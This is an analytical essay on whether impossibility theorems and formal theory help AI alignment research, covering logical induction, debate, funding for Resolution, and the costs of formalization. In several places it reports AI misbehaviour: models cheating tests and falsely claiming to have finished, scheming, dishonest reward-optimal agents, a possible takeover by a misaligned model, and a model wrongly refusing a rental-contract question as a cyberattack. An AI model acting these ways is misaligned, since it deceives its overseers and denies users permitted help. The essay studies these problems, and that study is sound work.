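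In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues supplied such probabilities with logical induction. They treat a sentence's probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices must not let any trader with an efficiently computable strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose shares in a sentence and its negation each cost 0.60. A trader could sell one of each for 1.20 and later pay out 1, for a sure profit of 0.20. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this forever, so their sum must approach 1.

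Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this condition, and that any algorithm that does will come to trust its later judgements. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a sentence a probability of at least 90%, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90% now. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the algorithm is confident in its later judgements without proving them right.

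Logical induction removes the original obstacle for beliefs, but its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It is also a theory of what to believe, so it does not determine which successor an agent should build. Twelve years after the obstacle appeared, Demski and colleagues sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. The obstacle clearly redirected this small field from proofs towards probabilities, but progress since then has been slow.

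### Whether the obstacle concerns real systems

Work on the Löbian obstacle belonged to the research programme on highly reliable agent designs. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes this programme as one of the most ambitious and controversial approaches to AI safety. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, wrote that he thought the theory was unlikely to apply to the advanced systems people would build, and noted that few AI researchers supported the work. He saw more promise in training systems to reason as people do. People judge plans, colleagues and their own future decisions without formal proofs, so a system that reasoned like them might never face the obstacle.

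Defenders answered that understanding reasoning and self-trust better would help developers foresee safety problems, even if no AI system ever implemented the formal theory. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it presents the obstacle as a source of insight and no longer as a limit on what engineers can build.

In another exchange, a defender of the obstacle's importance imagined a person running as a computer program who wants to modify their own mind a billion times. To keep the total risk of disaster below 1%, the average risk per change has to be about one in a hundred billion. The defender knew of no way to reach such confidence except formally verified proofs. But a proof is reliable only if its formal model of the mind and machine is accurate, and the chance of an error in that model is surely greater than one in a hundred billion. So an agent that needs this much confidence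 would be in trouble even without Löb's theorem.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling, thinks the obstacle matters for a system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but would rather see research on systems in which the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed. This seems the more useful direction for now, because developers choose today's models by training and testing them, which is outside the technique class. The proposal to run only code with a checkable proof of safety comes closest to that class, but it would face the obstacle only if the system could also replace its proof checker and had to prove that everything the new checker approved would be safe.

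### What complexity theorists had to work with

The relativization, natural proofs and algebrization barriers all came from studying successful proofs. Decades of failed attempts also partly explain how complexity theorists could prove the later two, but relativization appeared only about four years after Cook posed the P versus NP question. Baker and his colleagues had a large stock of successful proofs about related questions, which was more useful than a history of failures. Hartmanis and colleagues point out that almost all results in the general theory of computation stay true when every machine has an oracle, and that complexity theorists had adapted most of their techniques from that theory. Each barrier explained why methods that worked on nearby problems would not work on P versus NP.

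Earlier barrier theorems also had a target that everyone accepted and nobody has had to revise. Alignment has such targets only in some areas. Researchers have stated exact questions about rewards, proxies and debate, but the four definitions of corrigibility conflict, and the formal definition of honesty excludes systems whose concepts differ from ours.

Successful proofs are even scarcer. Alignment has plenty of failed proposals, such as those in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, but most were informal. The exact property that informal proposals share is hard to find, which may be why the 2026 theorem had to define its technique class partly by what developers know. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had an exact theorem, but they took it from logic, and hardly anyone had built the kind of method it restricts.

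Complexity theorists can also recognize when a proof has escaped a barrier. When a proof contradicts an oracle result, as Nisan's did, others can examine it to find the step that does not relativize. A developer who trains a system by a method outside some class of techniques has no comparable evidence of success, because good behaviour may only show that the system has learned to satisfy its evaluators.

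Debate comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. It has an exact target and a series of protocols that provably reach it under stated assumptions, for any oracle that stands in for human judgement. Someone could try to prove that every protocol of this kind needs something like the newest protocol's stability assumption. A protocol that didn't need it would then be a way around the barrier that anyone could check.

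## Whether formalization is a good use of research effort

Funding for alignment theory rose sharply in 2026. In June Geoffrey Irving, co-inventor of debate and former chief scientist of UK AISI, and several colleagues founded Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent, to pursue theory on a large scale. Its only funder so far is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The founders aim for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A job notice placed at Resolution's request in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* in August put its staff at nearly 30.

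Other organizations want similar results. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks for both guarantees and impossibility results about scalable oversight, the family of methods in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders include cryptographers, wants to work out what can and can't be achieved under explicit assumptions.

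Resolution's founders hope for asymptotic guarantees, which would show that a training method's chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. They would prove these guarantees under simplifying assumptions and use experiments to bring real training closer to the assumptions. They do not expect to prove that a superintelligent system is safe. They also count obstacles as results, and one reason they give for staying outside the AI companies is that, if they find only obstacles, they can say so more loudly as outsiders.

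### What a barrier could tell a stalled field

When a research method keeps failing, there are usually several possible explanations. The method may be incapable of working, it may work but be hard to get right, or too few people may have tried it. Suppose each explanation starts with a probability of one third, and five years without progress would be certain under the first, 90% likely under the second and 95% likely under the third. After five such years, the probabilities are 35%, 32% and 33%, so researchers have learned almost nothing about whether to continue. A theorem that no method of this kind can work would establish that the first explanation is correct, and its proof would show which property of these methods a new method has to avoid.

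In alignment, the third explanation is a serious possibility. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau and colleagues' write-up of a talk Irving gave in October 2025, estimates that all alignment research so far totals a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches.

In an interview Tom Reed recorded for the careers organization 80,000 Hours on 29 June 2026, Irving said that an obstacle may be a reason to slow down, or to spend more data and care on an algorithm that might fail. It may also be a test that any new algorithm has to pass, which makes a good one easier to find. He pointed out that the three barriers to resolving P versus NP are among the most celebrated results in complexity theory, and he hopes theorists will bring this respect for negative results to alignment.

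Theory can also address situations that nobody can test yet. According to Irving, current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours. Experiments on these models therefore cannot show whether a debate with hundreds of turns favours the honest side. Researchers can work that out with a mathematical model if it describes the debaters well enough.

Lau and colleagues say that there is no widely accepted argument that alignment is easy or that it is hard, and that evidence of hardness would matter for policy and deployment decisions. But a barrier theorem leaves other methods open, so by itself it is weak evidence about how hard the whole problem is. It becomes a reason to slow down if the methods that companies rely on belong to the technique class and the known ways around the theorem are slower or more expensive. Irving thinks this could happen.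 He suggests that a temporary pause would let companies use safer algorithms that are perhaps 2 to 10 times slower, which they are unlikely to do while racing. A theorem that separated the faster algorithms from the slower ones would give such a pause a definite purpose.

Irving's own case for slowing down does not depend on any theorem. Asked when the right time would be, he answered "Now", because he thinks superintelligence is already too close. A barrier theorem would be needed only to persuade governments that reject this reasoning, and they may not find a theorem about a simplified model any more convincing.

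### The case for experiments

Experiments have produced most of the methods that make today's models behave acceptably, including training on human feedback, which Resolution's founders call the primary alignment technique. Irving thinks this success explains why the companies do so little theory, and he concedes that they may be right.

Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, is one defender of the empirical view. Irving, who worked with him at OpenAI, recalls from their discussions in 2018 or 2019 that Amodei thought good behaviour would generalize if developers trained a model on it and then scaled the model up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent interview with Amodei for the related suggestion that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve performance on tasks that are hard to check.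 If he is right, nobody needs an exact definition of good behaviour, because models will learn the concept from examples.

There is some evidence that behaviour generalizes this way, though not always in the right direction. Irving mentions work at OpenAI in which training on good behaviour in some areas improved behaviour in others. He also mentions a model that began to express admiration for dictators after being trained to write insecure code.

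Irving's main example of bad generalization is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022. Its developers trained it to answer factual questions without racism, but after they also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Reed objected that more capable models should generalize better. Irving replied that Anthropic's Fable had recently treated his question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack. These anecdotes show that generalization can fail, but they are weak evidence about how a much more capable system would behave.

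Irving has a better argument, based on the consequences of failure. If each new generation of models has a 20% chance of being less capable than intended and a 20% chance of being misaligned, the chance of avoiding every alignment failure over five generations is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Developers notice a weak model and train another, but a misaligned model that is capable enough might take control and leave nobody the chance to try again. So developers have good reason to want to know about alignment failures in advance, but this doesn't show that theory can provide that knowledge.

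The history of obfuscated arguments suggests theory and experiment are hard to separate. Beth Barnes found the problem at OpenAI by having people debate physics questions in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found and fixed several other flaws in the rules before getting stuck on this one. Irving says a theoretical model of the problem is easy to write down, and that the problem affects every known form of scalable oversight. The experiment was needed to find the problem, and the model helps explain why small changes to the rules of debate do not remove it.

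Another objection is that formal work may arrive too late. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is only two to three years away. Resolution has recruited Demski and Garrabrant, whose work on trust between agents grew out of the Löbian obstacle. But their teammate Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that their research is "unlikely to be very useful if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is developed soon". He gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race towards it.

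Irving hopes that alignment needs only shallow mathematics. He thinks good theorists might find, within six months or a year, a useful way to model a fast reasoner with strong but imperfect heuristics, because hardly anyone has tried. He agrees that the prospects are poor if the problem needs decades of deep theory.

Even a company that relies mainly on experiments can see theory as insurance. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million, about 5% of Resolution's grant, for the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI created. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's explanation that some research should matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

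### Adversaria and Basinland

The value of a barrier theorem also depends on why alignment is difficult. Lau and colleagues describe two possible worlds, borrowing the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that differ in which assumptions of complexity theory are true.

In the first world, Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training and deployment produce capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. A solution has to work in the worst case, and a partial one is dangerous because it creates a false sense of security.

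In the second, Basinland, alignment is a search. Training has many basins of attraction, regions of behaviour that further training tends to pull a system towards. Developers have to get the system close enough to a good basin for automated methods and other AI systems to do the rest. Small errors are tolerable, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one.

Suppose a safeguard fails on one input in a million and a system handles 10,000 inputs a day. If those inputs turn up by chance, the safeguard will fail about once every 100 days, and people may be able to detect and repair each failure. If the system can find those inputs and steer towards them, the safeguard may fail on the first day. A theorem that every safeguard of this kind fails on some input is decisive in the second case. In the first case, people mainly need to know how common and how harmful the failures are,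 which the theorem doesn't establish.

Most of the barriers proved so far for alignment are worst-case results like this, so they matter more in Adversaria than in Basinland. For example, Theorem 5.2 of Friedl and colleagues shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how often, which is what matters in Basinland. Their Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal for the reward is dishonest. Training that reaches an optimum therefore cannot produce an honest agent, so this theorem matters in both worlds. Irving worries about algorithms of this type, which have no good equilibrium and so go wrong whenever developers train hard enough. A proof that a whole class of realistic algorithms has this defect would be much more useful than another proof that failure is possible.

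Nobody knows how much worst-case obstacles matter in practice, and Lau and colleagues suggest that the answer may depend partly on how people train and deploy AI systems. Irving told Reed that nobody will be able to specify a superintelligent system's utility function precisely before it is too late, and that the only hope is that the target need not be so precise. Irving, a leading advocate of looking for obstacles, is therefore hoping that worst-case obstacles matter less. Holding both positions is reasonable if he is unsure how much the obstacles matter, but his hope is a reason to favour theorems about where training usually leads over theorems about what it might conceivably do.

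### An estimate of what a barrier is worth

A rough calculation shows when a barrier theorem is worth the effort. Suppose 20 researchers will spend five more years on a line of work unless a barrier theorem persuades them to stop. Persuading all of them saves S = 100 researcher-years. Finding and proving the theorem takes C = 10 researcher-years, including failed attempts. Let p be the probability that the barrier applies to the real problem, which requires that the target statement be faithful to that problem and that the technique class cover what the researchers are doing.

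If the barrier isn't true of the real problem, the researchers have abandoned a line that was still open. Suppose such a line has a 10% chance of success, and that success would be worth V researcher-years of ordinary work. The expected loss is then 0.1V, and the net value of the barrier is

pS − C − (1 − p) × 0.1V.

With p = 0.6 and V = 1,000, this gives 60 − 10 − 40 = 10 researcher-years, a small gain. The result changes quickly as success becomes more valuable:

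| Value of success (V) | Net value if p = 0.6 | Net value if p = 0.95 | Lowest p that avoids a loss | The same if the proof costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 80 | 55% | 50% |
| 10,000 | −350 | 35 | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| 100,000 | −3,950 | −415 | 99.1% | 99.0% |

Whether formalization has positive net value depends on p, and the required p rises with the stakes. The labour saved and the labour spent on the proof matter only when success is worth little more than the work. A method that solved alignment would surely be worth more than 1,000 researcher-years, since researchers have already spent more than that looking for one. If fidelity and coverage each have an independent 80% chance of being good enough, p is 64%. To reach the 91.8% in the second row, each would need a chance of about 96%.

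This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts only saved labour as a benefit. A true barrier might also stop a company from relying on a method that would fail. Suppose V is 10,000 and a true barrier would prevent an expected loss of 1,000 researcher-years, the same as the expected loss from abandoning an open line. The lowest acceptable p then falls to about 48%. A barrier is therefore far more valuable when developers are about to trust the method with something important than when only theorists study it.

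Researchers can also respond to a barrier without abandoning the line of research. Suppose five of the 20 researchers continue and keep half of the original chance of success, because the first few people on a problem usually contribute the most. The barrier then saves 75 researcher-years instead of 100, but the expected loss from a mistaken barrier falls by half. With p = 0.6 and V = 10,000, the net value improves from −350 to −165. Complexity theorists had a similar reason to keep some people working on problems that oracle results seemed to put out of reach, as Nisan's success with interactive proofs showed.

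The calculation leaves out the risk of false comfort. Suppose a barrier rules out methods that judge a system only by its answers, and a company adds a tool that inspects the system's internals. The theorem no longer applies, but that isn't evidence that the new method works. If managers or regulators think it is, the barrier may do harm even though it is true. Guarantees carry a similar risk. Resolution's founders want real training to come close enough to their theorems' assumptions to justify some confidence, even where those assumptions do not strictly hold. They acknowledge that a proof about a toy model can never make further experiments redundant. How much confidence the proof justifies depends on how far reality is from its assumptions, which the proof cannot measure.

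### What cheaper proofs change

Resolution's strongest practical argument is that theory may be easier to automate than experiment. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can reward an AI system for each correct proof without relying on human judgment. Someone usually has to interpret the result of an alignment experiment. The founders wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", because proofs help researchers decide which automated work is making real progress.

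AI systems have become much better at proving theorems. Resolution's founders cite the recent refutation of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. That result came from running AI systems without supervision on a large set of well-defined problems. For alignment, the founders expect to start with people and AI systems taking turns on one large piece of research.

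These advances mainly reduce the effort a proof takes, C, the input that matters least in the estimate above. If proofs took no effort, the required p would fall from 91.8% to 90.9% in the table's second row. Easier proofs would let researchers prove many more barriers, but if most of these were about poor stand-ins for the real problems, the field would have more mistaken reasons to abandon good work.

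The unit distance conjecture had an exact statement decades before any AI system worked on it. Alignment theorists usually have to write the exact statement of a problem themselves, and a proof checker cannot test whether it is the right one. For example, Yao's definition of a perfectly safe policy allows a system that always gives the same harmless output. A checker would accept any correct proof about that definition, even if the theorem had little to do with useful AI. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they say today's models have less of the necessary judgement than the best human researchers.

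Two of those founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* with Bowkis and others. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People can reliably supervise some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. But alignment research also includes fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a laboratory honesty test implies about a system's behaviour elsewhere. Deciding whether a formal definition captures corrigibility seems to be the same kind of task, because it also requires judging how well a stand-in represents something that nobody can measure directly.

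Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems may make worse mistakes on such tasks than people do, even if the systems are not trying to sabotage anything. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The systems may also claim success when a task is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A system that had to formalize "does not manipulate people" and prove a theorem about it might similarly choose a wrong definition that made the theorem easy to prove. The proof would be correct, and a proof checker would accept it without testing whether the definition matched the intended meaning.

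An error in a shared definition can also affect every result that uses it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all depend on the same assumption. Suppose the probability of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers were independent, the probability would fall to about 0.1%. But if there is still a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability is about 5%, or 50 times higher. Ten theorems that use one definition of honesty would have the same weakness, even if a computer had checked every proof.

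Automation can still help people choose definitions. Irving imagines researchers proposing a definition while AI systems derive its consequences, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments. Such a system might quickly discover that a proposed definition of safety allows a machine that does nothing or, as Nayebi found by hand, that a perfectly corrigible agent can leave its owner worse off than shutdown would. This would remove many bad definitions early. It would be less useful against a definition whose consequences look reasonable in every case people think of, but which fails in unfamiliar situations that a more capable system might reach.

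Barriers can also improve definitions. RESI points out that cryptographers develop definitions and constructions together, and that an impossibility result may show that a problem needs a new formulation. Something similar has happened with reward hacking, where later researchers replaced the strict requirement of Skalse and colleagues with a weaker one that a training method can meet. A barrier with a low p can therefore be worth having if researchers respond by revising the target statement instead of giving up the problem.
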